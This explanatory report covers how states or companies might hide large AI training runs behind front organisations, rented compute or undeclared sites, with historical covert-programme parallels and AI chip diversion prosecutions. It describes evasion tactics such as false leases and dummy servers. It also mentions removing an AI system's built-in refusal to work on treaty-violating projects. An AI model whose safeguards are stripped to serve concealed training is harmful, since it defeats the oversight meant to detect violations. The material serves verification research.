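# Detecting concealed large-scale AI training behind front organisations and rented compute

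## What a secret training programme would have to hide

In concealed large-scale AI training, a state or company builds a powerful AI model and hides the work from people who would object to it or have a right to know. Training a large model takes months of calculation on thousands of specialised chips, which someone must buy, house, power and cool. Each of these steps leaves traces, but the developer can take each one in someone else's name, such as that of a data centre that rents out its machines or a front organisation, which has a real or apparent ordinary business but secretly acts for another party.

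Interest in finding secret training programmes comes largely from proposals to limit AI development by international agreement, though no such agreement is in force. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to something much smaller, a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Days earlier David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had dismissed relying on Chinese commitments, saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify" (quoted by the Associated Press in *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation*, 2026). Whether anyone could verify compliance is partly a technical question, and it remains unsettled. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper with Chinese and Western authors, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) judge that the available methods vary in maturity and need more research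 and testing.

### Training runs and how to count them

Training adjusts a model's billions of internal numbers until the model handles its data well. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write code. Both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and both use compute (computing power). The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, the long computation that produces a model, while FLOP per second measures the speed of the machines. Rules use both measures, which are easy to confuse.

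AI chips are processors that do many of these multiplications at once and have very fast memory beside them. Analysts usually measure a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. During training the chips must keep exchanging intermediate results, so operators wire them into a cluster, a group linked tightly enough to work on one task. Inference can run on many small groups. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts the use of compute as large-scale when it takes thousands of AI chips for several months.

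Take 10,000 H100s. Each can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in theory. Chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that they reach 40% of that speed, and let them work for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The cluster would draw roughly 10 to 13 megawatts (MW), depending on how hard the servers work and how much of the cooling is included. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states might enforce AI agreements, uses 10 MW for a site of this size. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) lists Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, at 200,000 chips, 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second, 300 MW and about $7 billion in hardware. That is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip, as assumed here, and 1.5 kilowatts per chip, which would put the example cluster at 15 MW, so the estimate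 of 10 to 13 MW is, if anything, a little low. At the same price per chip, the hardware would cost about $350 million.

A secret programme can use a smaller site if it trains for longer. Half as many chips running for twice as long do the same work on half the power, and smaller sites are harder to find. However, the model arrives months later, and a delay of that length matters in AI development.

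*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10²⁵ FLOP. AI has advanced a long way since, but training compute has grown less than one might expect. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and some much less, according to the Chinese news site ITHome (*Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*). He credited better algorithms with much of the recent progress. A hidden run of the example's size, 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, could therefore matter a good deal if the people behind it had algorithms about as good as Anthropic's. That is a big condition, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers.

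### Thresholds in proposals and in law

Rule-makers focus on compute because outsiders have some hope of checking it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* points out that large models need it, that large installations can be physically detected, that chips and their output can be counted, and that one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute, or the size of a cluster, above which a rule applies. Its defenders accept that it is a crude measure. Pistillo (2024), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, treats a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, because compute does not precisely indicate how harmful a model may be.

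Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits in four proposals for international agreements, by Scher and colleagues, Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP, and *Beyond Training* (2026) lists this threshold as already in force. Laws in California, New York and Illinois all set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The table's dates come from the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026) and the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The last column shows how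 long the cluster in the example would need to reach each figure, calculated by simple division.

| Proposal or law | Training compute | Effect | Time for 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (proposal) | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban; monitoring from 10²² | 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues (proposal) | 10²⁵ FLOP | Ban | 29 days |
| Miotti and colleagues (proposal) | 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban; licence from 10²⁵ | 8 years (licence: 29 days) |
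| Aguirre (proposal) | 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban; licence from 10²⁵ | 8 years (licence: 29 days) |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Extra duties; in force | 29 days |
| California | 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency duties since January 2026 | 290 days |
| New York | 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency duties, due January 2027 | 290 days |
| Illinois | 10²⁶ FLOP | Transparency duties and audits, mostly from January 2028 | 290 days |

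A 90-day run on this cluster would violate the two strictest proposals and need a licence under the other two. It would fall under the EU's rules but not under any of the three American statutes. ITHome reports that since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the American threshold to 10²⁵ for large developers.

Three of the proposals also limit a cluster's computing power, regardless of what it is used for. Miotti and colleagues would forbid anything faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, the theoretical speed of 10,000 H100s. Aguirre would allow ten times that speed. Scher and colleagues would start monitoring at 16 H100s, which at 40% utilisation would need about five years to reach their own ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP. A 2023 American executive order made cloud companies report clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second with fast internal networks, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of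 AI Compute* (2026). The government has since rescinded the order, and the Trump administration's voluntary scheme for frontier models names no compute figure, according to Mondaq.

None of the laws in the table forbids a training run. The American ones centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The European Commission has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Yet the starting point everywhere is a number that the developer supplies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no jurisdiction among those it examined with an independent technical means of checking that number or detecting an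 undisclosed run. China's binding rules instead apply when a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. Regulators can then examine training data and algorithms, but a model never offered to the public seems to fall outside those rules.

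### Four facts and three disguises

Writers on verification usually split the problem in two. Baker and colleagues distinguish undeclared use of known data centres from hidden data centres, and Wasil and colleagues draw much the same line between unauthorised training and unauthorised sites. Front companies and rented machines require a finer split into four separate facts: who owns the chips, who uses them, where they are and what they compute. Knowing one often gives little information about the others. Pilz and colleagues, for example, warn that the location of a supercomputer does not establish who uses it, since many systems are available remotely through cloud services.

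| Disguise | Owner | User | Location | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front company buys the chips | Hidden | Hidden, if the front poses as the user | Open, unless the front gives a false address | Unaffected |
| Rental contract | Open | Hidden from outsiders; hidden from the provider too if the tenant is a front | Open | Provider can see how much, seldom what |
| Disguised building | Open in the sales records | Open or hidden, depending on the buyer | Hidden | Unaffected |

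A front company puts an innocent name on the order, the invoice and the customs form. A shell company is a front with little or no business of its own, which exists to buy, hold or sign for someone else. Wasil and colleagues name shell corporations as the obvious way to evade financial monitoring. But 10,000 chips that arrive under a false name still need a building and 10 MW of power. If the front passes them to a buyer or country other than the declared one, a practice called diversion, investigators can look for that second set of movements too.

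When a developer rents compute, using chips that another party owns and houses, the data centre and its owner can operate openly, and only the customer's identity is in doubt. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that developers could rent capacity in other jurisdictions to avoid checks that depend on where chips are or where a seller shipped them. However, the provider knows how many chips the customer used and for how long, which is better evidence than satellite images. Detection then depends on the provider's know-your-customer check, in which it must establish who the customer is and who controls that customer.

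Disguising a building hides a data centre's location but not its paperwork. In verification terms, the building is an undeclared site, meaning a data centre or part of one that its operator has not reported to an authority entitled to know about it. Unless a front company bought the chips, the seller's records still lead to the owner.

None of the three disguises hides the fourth fact, what a cluster is computing, but at present a concealer barely needs to disguise it because outsiders cannot see it. AI companies routinely keep the compute behind their models secret for competitive reasons, and McCandlish acknowledged that publishing Anthropic's figures had a downside, so secrecy alone is not proof of a hidden run. A government or company that lawfully owns its chips and keeps them in a known data centre could therefore hide a forbidden run by calling it something else. Customs records and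 aerial photographs would not reveal this. An agreement could require operators to produce logs of how they had used their machines, as War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* suggests. The same article describes the Cold War test-ban talks, which ended in a treaty that left out underground nuclear tests, the category that would have needed intrusive checks. AI negotiators could be similarly tempted to regulate data centres but not the computation done in them.

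### Who hides and who looks

Some motives for hiding a training run exist today, and others are still hypothetical. A party to a treaty that capped training would have a strong motive, but no such treaty exists. A firm that needed a licence for its largest runs might hide one to avoid delay or refusal. The laws in the table require disclosure but no licence, so they create a milder temptation to understate a number. Export controls, which limit the chips a seller may supply to particular buyers and places, already give buyers a reason to hide. US-led restrictions bar China from the most advanced AI chips, and Baker and colleagues counted more than a dozen countries under American controls in 2025. They add that the controls, though aimed at military uses, also catch benign ones. A buyer with an ordinary business plan may therefore use the same false paperwork as a weapons laboratory.

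Among those looking for a secret programme, treaty inspectors would have the best access, if a treaty created them. Intelligence agencies do not need the suspect's consent, and Wasil and colleagues list five methods that a state can use without it: remote sensing, informants inside the programme, monitoring of energy use, customs data and financial intelligence. Chip sellers and cloud providers see the orders and contracts, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board compares their potential role to that of banks, which must verify identities to prevent money laundering. Journalists and independent researchers work from public documents and commercial satellite images.

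Open research can miss AI supercomputers even when nobody is hiding them. Pilz and colleagues searched company announcements, existing lists and the web for AI supercomputers, and estimated that their dataset covered only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity as of March 2025. Much of the rest presumably belongs to firms that never published the details. Any method for finding hidden clusters therefore has to distinguish them from those that are merely private. Two measures of how well it does this are the detection rate, which is the share of hidden clusters it catches, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of innocent ones it wrongly flags.

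Any state or company could try to conceal a training programme. An American laboratory evading a future licence would face much the same physical constraints as a Chinese one evading a treaty. Most of the public evidence concerns Chinese buyers and American export rules, because that is where rules exist and where prosecutors and reporters have looked. It therefore does not show which country is more likely to train a model in secret.

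Evading export controls is also not the same as training in secret. Someone who obtains restricted chips through a front company may resell them, rent them out, run inference on them, or train a model and publish it. Conversely, a secret programme that used lawfully bought chips would never appear in an export-control case. Chips that reach many buyers in small lots also do not form a working cluster until someone gathers and connects them. The cases show that a false buyer can get past a seller and that a rental contract can separate the user from the owner, at least for a time. They also record the mistakes and documents that gave people away. They cannot yield a detection rate, because the public record contains only the schemes that somebody caught, and nobody knows how many others there were.

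## Historical cases: secret programmes behind civilian fronts and what exposed them

There is no publicly confirmed case of a state training a large AI model in secret. The nearest evidence comes from older programmes that governments hid behind civilian bodies. Biopreparat in the Soviet Union and Al Hakam in Iraq worked on biological weapons, Kalaye Electric in Iran worked on enriching uranium, and the American ship Glomar Explorer was sent to raise a sunken submarine. Inspectors, historians and released archives have documented all four well enough to show how each cover worked and what exposed it.

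### Biopreparat and the defector

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or transfer biological weapons, but it gives nobody the right to inspect. According to slides on the Soviet programme from the University of Maryland (2013), Britain's draft provided for verification, but American and Soviet negotiators removed it. In 1973, a year after signing the convention, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* describes it as a civilian pharmaceutical and vaccine company that had about forty facilities and served as a cover for weapons work. Among other things, its institutes tried to make antibiotic-resistant anthrax and plague bacteria.

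The cover stories, known as legends, came in layers. People living near an institute heard that it did civilian research. This was partly true. The Maryland slides put real civilian work, kept up for appearances, at about 15% of the total. Staff further in learned that the institute was working on defence against biological attack. Only people with a special clearance officially knew that the weapons were offensive. At Vector, the virus institute, 30 of 4,200 employees held that clearance. The Federation of American Scientists gives a much larger share of genuine work, with staff split about evenly between weapons and cures. The two figures are hard to reconcile, but under either one the institutes had plenty of real civilian work to show visitors.

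Two KGB departments in each Biopreparat institute controlled its documents and communications. *Pravda* reported that the Biological Weapons Convention had come into force but did not print the articles that banned the weapons, and Biopreparat scientists later said that nobody had told them about the ban. Igor Domaradski, who headed the organisation's research council, doubted that many of them were fooled about the purpose of their work.

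An anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979 made Western governments suspicious, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Because the outbreak pointed to a military laboratory upwind of the victims, it did little to expose the nominally civilian institutes. Their cover held for sixteen years, until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the scale of the system. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) recounts this from Soviet documents.

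After Pasechnik gave his evidence, the British and American ambassadors protested privately in May 1990. In August the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons." Western experts first visited the sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious than before. Russia admitted the Soviet violation in a joint statement in September 1992. The public learned little in the meantime. The Spectator (1993) noted the following January that Pasechnik's name had never before appeared in the British press.

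Soviet leaders also deceived one another. According to Hoffman, the Politburo member in charge of the arms industry sent President Mikhail Gorbachev a selective account of the programme the day after the ambassadors' protest. Months earlier, the defence minister had blocked a foreign ministry proposal to exchange some information with the Americans. The Maryland slides name just four officials who knew everything. Diplomats who sign an AI agreement might likewise not know that another part of their government is breaking it.

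### Al Hakam and the missing growth medium

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction, and a UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected the country to check that it had. Iraq denied having biological weapons and declared that Al Hakam, a desert plant 60 km from Baghdad, would produce vaccines or single-cell protein, an animal feed made from microbes.

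Iraq built Al Hakam in about ten months of 1988 to make biological weapons, according to *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq* (2005), a history by UNSCOM's successor, UNMOVIC. The presence of foreign contractors had exposed the purpose of Iraq's earlier chemical weapons complex, so Iraq used none at Al Hakam. It also issued equipment contracts in the names of other Iraqi organisations. Coalition aircraft never bombed the plant, because the Coalition had not identified it.

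When UN inspectors first visited the Iraqi plant in September 1991, they noticed air-defence units around the perimeter, bunker-style buildings and a weak commercial case for making feed there. But their samples were negative, and the plant had so little equipment for containing dangerous germs that they thought nobody would make them there. The inspectors, who were weapons experts, had judged the plant by the standards of their own laboratories. Iraq later explained that it had accepted some risk of contamination.

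Imports gave the inspectors a better lead. Hospitals use small amounts of growth medium, a nutrient mixture in which bacteria grow, to diagnose infections. UNSCOM (1995) found that an Iraqi state import agency had bought nearly 39,000 kg of it in 1988, supposedly for the Ministry of Health. Iraq declared that its hospitals used less than 200 kg of all such media a year. At that rate the shipment would have lasted about 195 years, but the manufacturer guaranteed it for only four to five.

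The inspectors then drew up a material balance, which compares what came into a country with what is still in stock and what people can show they used:

39 tonnes imported − 22 tonnes found in storage ≈ 17 tonnes unaccounted for

Details of the order were also evidence against the medical explanation. The medium came in drums of 25 to 100 kg, although it spoils quickly once opened and hospitals normally buy packs of 1 kg or less. The order also left out the types that hospitals use most. Iraq said the order was a one-off mistake. It said that hospitals had received the missing 17 tonnes and that rioters had destroyed the medium and the paperwork after the war. It produced documents to prove part of this and later admitted that it had "recreated" them. Meanwhile, the Ministry of Health had kept buying its usual small quantities through its own import division.

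UNSCOM also questioned the companies that Iraq had approached. One confirmed that Iraq had tried to order virulent anthrax strains, which Iraq denied. Iraq had also falsified the end-user certificate for one of Al Hakam's fermenters, naming a different site and organisation.

None of this showed where the missing growth medium had gone, but it left Iraq without a believable explanation. In July 1995, under pressure over the medium, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents in bulk at Al Hakam. The following month Hussein Kamel, who had overseen the programme, defected. Iraq then admitted that it had also used a vaccine plant at Al Dawrah and an agricultural research centre, Al Fudaliyah, and had filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents.

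UNMOVIC acknowledges that inspectors visited Al Dawrah repeatedly from 1991 to 1995 and mistakenly judged it legitimate. Iraq had done little more to convert the plant than pause vaccine production and put up some brick walls. Governments also passed on tips about suspected sites, some of which Iraq had not declared, but none of the sites that inspectors visited on these tips turned out to have belonged to the programme.

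### Kalaye Electric and the uranium particles

Centrifuges spin uranium hexafluoride gas to raise the share of the isotope uranium-235. That isotope makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, a few per cent of the uranium in most reactor fuel and around 90% of the uranium in weapons. Kalaye Electric, a subsidiary of Iran's atomic energy organisation, was reportedly registered as a watch factory, according to Iran Watch. Iran later said it was the main site for centrifuge development from 1997 to 2002.

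Kalaye's cover began to fail in August 2002, when an Iranian opposition group revealed a large enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. The group said that Iran had disguised the plant as an anti-desertification project and managed it through Kalaye, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Iran Nuclear Update 2003* (2003). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states declare their nuclear material, raised this with Iran in February 2003. Iran conceded that Kalaye had made centrifuge parts but insisted that nobody had tested them with nuclear material there or anywhere else in the country, according to the first of the IAEA's three 2003 reports titled *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003).

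The IAEA wanted to check this claim by environmental sampling. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and a laboratory measures the mix of isotopes in any microscopic uranium particles the cloths pick up. Handling uranium gas releases such particles, and cleaning rarely removes them all. Particles whose enrichment matches nothing on the state's declared list show that the list is incomplete.

Iran refused for months to let the IAEA take samples at Kalaye. In March it kept inspectors out of one building, saying it had no keys. When it allowed sampling in August, the inspectors found that Iran had considerably modified the premises since their first visit, which the IAEA warned might affect the results. Iran said it was turning a storeroom into a laboratory. The samples still contained particles of low-enriched and highly enriched uranium that matched nothing in Iran's declared stock, and the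 IAEA raised this with Iran on 16 September. On 21 October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges at Kalaye with uranium gas.

In addition to the particles, inspectors had found that 1.9 kg of uranium gas was missing from two small cylinders. Iran first blamed leaking valves but later admitted that the gas had been used in the tests. The IAEA's centrifuge experts had also concluded that Iran could not have developed centrifuges as advanced as those at Natanz from published papers and simulations alone.

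Iran said that it had never enriched uranium beyond 1.2% in centrifuges and that the highly enriched particles had arrived on imported parts. In September 2005 the IAEA's director general found that the sampling results tended, "on balance", to support a foreign origin for most of the highly enriched uranium (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2005). The particles exposed secret tests and pointed to a foreign supplier, but they did not show that Iran had made weapons-grade material.

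### The Glomar Explorer and the stolen document

In 1970 American intelligence chiefs gave the highest priority to recovering a Soviet submarine that lay more than 16,500 feet (about 5,000 metres) down in the North Pacific, according to Bennett (2024). The CIA contracted Summa Corporation, owned by the industrialist Howard Hughes, to build a recovery ship, the Glomar Explorer. The cover story was that Hughes meant to mine manganese nodules from the ocean floor. This cover was chosen because deep-sea mining was in its infancy and potentially quite profitable, according to a May 1974 memo to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger quoted by Gizmodo. Because the industry was new, outsiders also had no normal practice to compare an odd-looking ship against.

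In June 1974, just before the ship sailed, thieves broke into Summa's offices and took a document that tied Hughes to the CIA and the ship. According to the CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN*, the agency asked the FBI for help, the FBI brought in the Los Angeles police, and the search itself attracted attention. By autumn reporters were hearing rumours. The CIA's director, William Colby, personally asked those who knew to keep quiet, and for a while they did.

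The *Los Angeles Times* published the first account on 7 February 1975. The columnist Jack Anderson broadcast the story on 18 March, and Seymour Hersh set it out in the *New York Times* the next day, according to the National Security Archive's *Project Azorian*. The cover had lasted through the recovery attempt of August 1974, which brought up only part of the submarine, and the CIA was preparing to go back for the rest. The exposure, which began with a burglary, ended that plan. By late June a Soviet ship was guarding the site, and the White House cancelled the second mission, according to the CIA's *Project AZORIAN*.

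### From suspicion to proof

In each case people had grounds for suspicion before they had proof, sometimes by many years.

| Case | Start under cover | First outside suspicion | Signal that broke the cover | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat | 1973 | 1979, anthrax outbreak near a military site | Defector, October 1989 | September 1992 |
| Al Hakam | 1988 | September 1991, first UN visit | Growth-medium imports, 1994–95 | July 1995 |
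| Kalaye Electric | By 1997 | August 2002, opposition group | Uranium particles, September 2003 | October 2003 |
| Glomar Explorer | Early 1970s | Autumn 1974, press rumours | Stolen document and press reports, 1974–75 | None at the time |

Pasechnik told the West more than any sample or invoice could have, without the Soviet Union's consent. But he could not make Moscow admit to the programme, and no inspectorate could have planned on his defection. The Glomar burglary was even more a matter of luck.

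Inspectors could look for evidence in imports and particles, and both relied on a record the suspect did not control, a foreign supplier's files in Iraq and the isotopes themselves in Iran. Both also drew out more specific cover stories. Each time Iraq or Iran explained an anomaly, with rioters or with leaking valves, it gave the inspectors another claim to test. A concealer who says little is harder to catch, and the Soviet Union could say little because its treaty had no inspectors. UNMOVIC concludes that Iraq could not completely hide its programme from a "comprehensive and intrusive" inspection regime. That is a fair reading of Al Hakam, but Iraq had lost a war, and no AI power is likely to accept similar inspections.

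### How far the comparison carries over to AI

AI training leaves no residue like the particles found at Kalaye. Once the operator has wiped the storage after a training run, swabbing the server room would reveal nothing about it. Heat and power use reveal a site only while the machines are running. Delay therefore helps someone concealing AI training more than it helped Iran. The IAEA waited about six months to take samples at Kalaye, about twice as long as the 90-day run described earlier would last.

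The biological cases are a closer match. UNMOVIC notes that all the equipment and materials for biological production also have legitimate uses, so none of them is clear evidence of forbidden work. The same is true of AI chips, and a data centre is even easier to convert than a vaccine plant. A cloud company could switch its machines from paying customers to a forbidden run by changing the software, and switch them back when inspectors arrived. Inspectors could also repeat their mistake at Al Hakam by dismissing a site as too crude or too badly cooled for a serious developer.

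Material balance can also be applied to computing, but with a serious weakness. UNSCOM could estimate what a hospital needs, whereas demand for computing has no obvious ceiling. A firm with ten times the chips its customers use can say that it expects to grow, as plenty of honest firms would. Baker and colleagues suggest a rougher check on whether a stated use makes sense, and give the example of a major AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. The type of equipment may reveal more than the amount, as drum sizes did in Iraq. For example, a buyer who claims to run many small inference jobs would have to explain why it ordered the fast network that a large training run needs.

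On the other hand, few companies make AI chips. Iraq responded to sanctions by researching how to produce its own growth medium, according to the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion. Nobody can improvise an advanced chip in that way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips through their narrow supply chain rather than trying to detect secret data centres. Accounting for AI chips would then serve the same purpose as UNSCOM's ledger in Iraq. A state with its own chip factories could obtain chips that foreign sellers have no record of, so inspectors would have to start counting at the factories.

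Like the export-control cases, these four are a biased sample, because all of them were caught. The Glomar Explorer might have kept its cover as a mining ship for a second voyage if thieves had burgled a different office. The sample is probably also biased in how the programmes were exposed. Inspectors publish reports, while intelligence services often keep their successes secret, so spying may have exposed more programmes than the public record shows. Iraq is a rare case that partly corrects for the bias towards programmes that were caught, because its admissions revealed what inspectors had missed. In 1995 it admitted weapons work at three seemingly civilian plants. Inspectors had visited all three but suspected only one. Three plants in one country are too few to give a detection rate, but they show that visiting the right building may not be enough.

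### Insiders in AI

Because physical evidence is so thin, proposals for verifying AI agreements rely heavily on people. Baker and colleagues describe three methods that depend on the difficulty of keeping a large group silent: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. To gauge the size of the group, they counted the contributors named in the technical papers on well-known models. They found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These counts leave out most of the people who build or supply data centres.

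Whistleblower programmes could offer anonymous reporting and financial rewards. Baker and colleagues also propose letting employees confidentially see some of what their employer has declared to the verifier. An engineer who does not know what the company declared cannot tell that a training run was left out, just as Biopreparat scientists who had never read the treaty could not easily recognise a breach of it.

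Staff may accidentally reveal a violation in interviews, because it is hard for a group to tell the same lie consistently. Baker and colleagues would limit the questions to a narrow, agreed scope to protect trade secrets. Interviews can also produce records. In Iran, the former head of centrifuge development showed the IAEA personal notebooks when no detailed technical reports were available, though only after Iran had admitted the tests.

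Intelligence services can recruit informants, intercept messages and break into networks. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies. They suggest that under an agreement between the United States and China, a third country with weak intelligence services could rely on each rival to watch the other. But such information can be badly wrong, as UN inspectors found when they followed up useless tips in Iraq.

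Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are "likely to be effective", while Baker and colleagues say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments strongly want an agreement to work, which may explain much of the difference. History gives more support to the cautious view, since Biopreparat employed thousands of people but had no major defector for sixteen years.

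A violator would try to keep the group small, well vetted and under surveillance. It could also divide the knowledge as Vector did, so that technicians see machines, engineers see code and only a few people know that the run is undeclared. Automation may shrink the group further, and AI has taken over much more programming and research since Baker and colleagues raised the point in 2025. They suggest that a treaty might require AI systems that do engineering work to refuse such projects and report them. A violator would then need someone to remove that behaviour, and that person could reveal the programme.

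These schemes are hardest to run in repressive states, because a formal programme needs the cooperation of the government it might embarrass. Baker and colleagues propose regular face-to-face meetings between staff and verifiers, so that a government cannot quietly cut off contact. But it could still coach the staff beforehand, punish them afterwards or threaten their families. Many staff might not want to talk anyway. Scientists at Soviet military institutes who knew of the treaty were told that the Americans were breaking it too and that their job was to defend the motherland. Pasechnik and Hussein Kamel both left their countries instead of reporting through an official channel at home. An offer of asylum may therefore do more than a hotline to bring such people forward under an AI treaty.

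## Investigations and indictments: front companies that bought AI chips

Iraq ordered equipment for its weapons plant in the names of other organisations. American prosecutors and reporters have described companies doing much the same with AI chips, the hardware a secret training programme would need most. The United States has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and for most of that time this has effectively been a ban. In January 2026 the government began licensing one older Nvidia model, the H200, case by case, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP, a congressional committee on competition with China. Chinese firms that want more can rent chips abroad, which is generally legal, or have someone else buy and forward them.

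These cases show how much hardware a front company can obtain, who notices, and how long it takes them to notice. There is no public evidence that any of the buyers meant to train a model in secret.

### Supermicro and Company-1

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people with diverting servers made by Super Micro Computer (Supermicro), a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan Liaw was a Supermicro co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The indictment does not name Supermicro, and prosecutors have not charged the company.

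The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes an alleged scheme in which Liaw and Chang, both of the seller, Supermicro, worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in about three weeks from late April 2025.

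Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which tries to estimate total smuggling, converts the $2.5 billion into roughly 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e, assuming that half were B200s, which are newer and faster than the H100. At the same ratio, the $510 million of chips shipped in three weeks comes to about 29,000 H100e, nearly three times the computing power of the 10,000-chip cluster used as an example earlier. Epoch AI says that only half of the $2.5 billion may have reached China, because the indictment gives a firm figure only for those three weeks.

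The red flag was that Company-1, according to prosecutors, "did not have the capacity to store or use" what it was buying. At the 1 to 1.5 kilowatts per chip assumed earlier, 80,000 chips would draw 80 to 120 MW, and a site of that size is hard to overlook.

Supermicro's compliance staff became uneasy because sales were growing so quickly. In the quarter that ended in June 2024, Company-1 was Supermicro's eleventh most profitable customer and brought in about $99.7 million, according to CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*. The compliance team audited Company-1 and paused shipments that October. It briefly paused them again in April 2025 and ordered another review that summer. Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) gives this sequence from the indictment.

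The defendants allegedly prepared a deception for each check. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with non-working replica servers. Days later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, asked Supermicro to hold all shipments to Company-1.

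A Commerce officer inspected the stock in December. Prosecutors say that beforehand, Sun and a broker used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and moved them onto the dummies and their boxes, while surveillance cameras filmed them. An inspector who only counts boxes and reads labels can miss such a swap, but switching on a few machines chosen at random would expose replicas that do not work.

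Bloomberg's sources identified Company-1 as OBON, a company in Bangkok, and the Chinese technology group Alibaba as one of several final customers. American authorities have not publicly accused either company. An Alibaba spokesperson said that the company had no business relationship with OBON, Supermicro or the brokers and had never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. Bloomberg could not reach OBON. Thai import records are decent evidence that Company-1 was OBON, because OBON's imports under the trade code for AI servers fell steeply around the time of the October 2024 pause and climbed in April and May 2025. The records do not help identify who received the servers.

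Supermicro's independent directors ended their investigation in August 2026. According to Supermicro (2026), they found no evidence that any current senior manager knew of the alleged scheme, and no direct sales to known restricted parties. The second finding does not rule out diversion, because the purpose of a front company is to avoid such direct sales. An earlier internal review, in 2024, had examined eleven export transactions and also found no diversion, although the alleged scheme was already running (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*).

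Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to start in March 2027. Bloomberg reported in May that Chang had also pleaded not guilty, but UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* reported in October that he had yet to appear in court.

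### Megaspeed and the 50,000 chips

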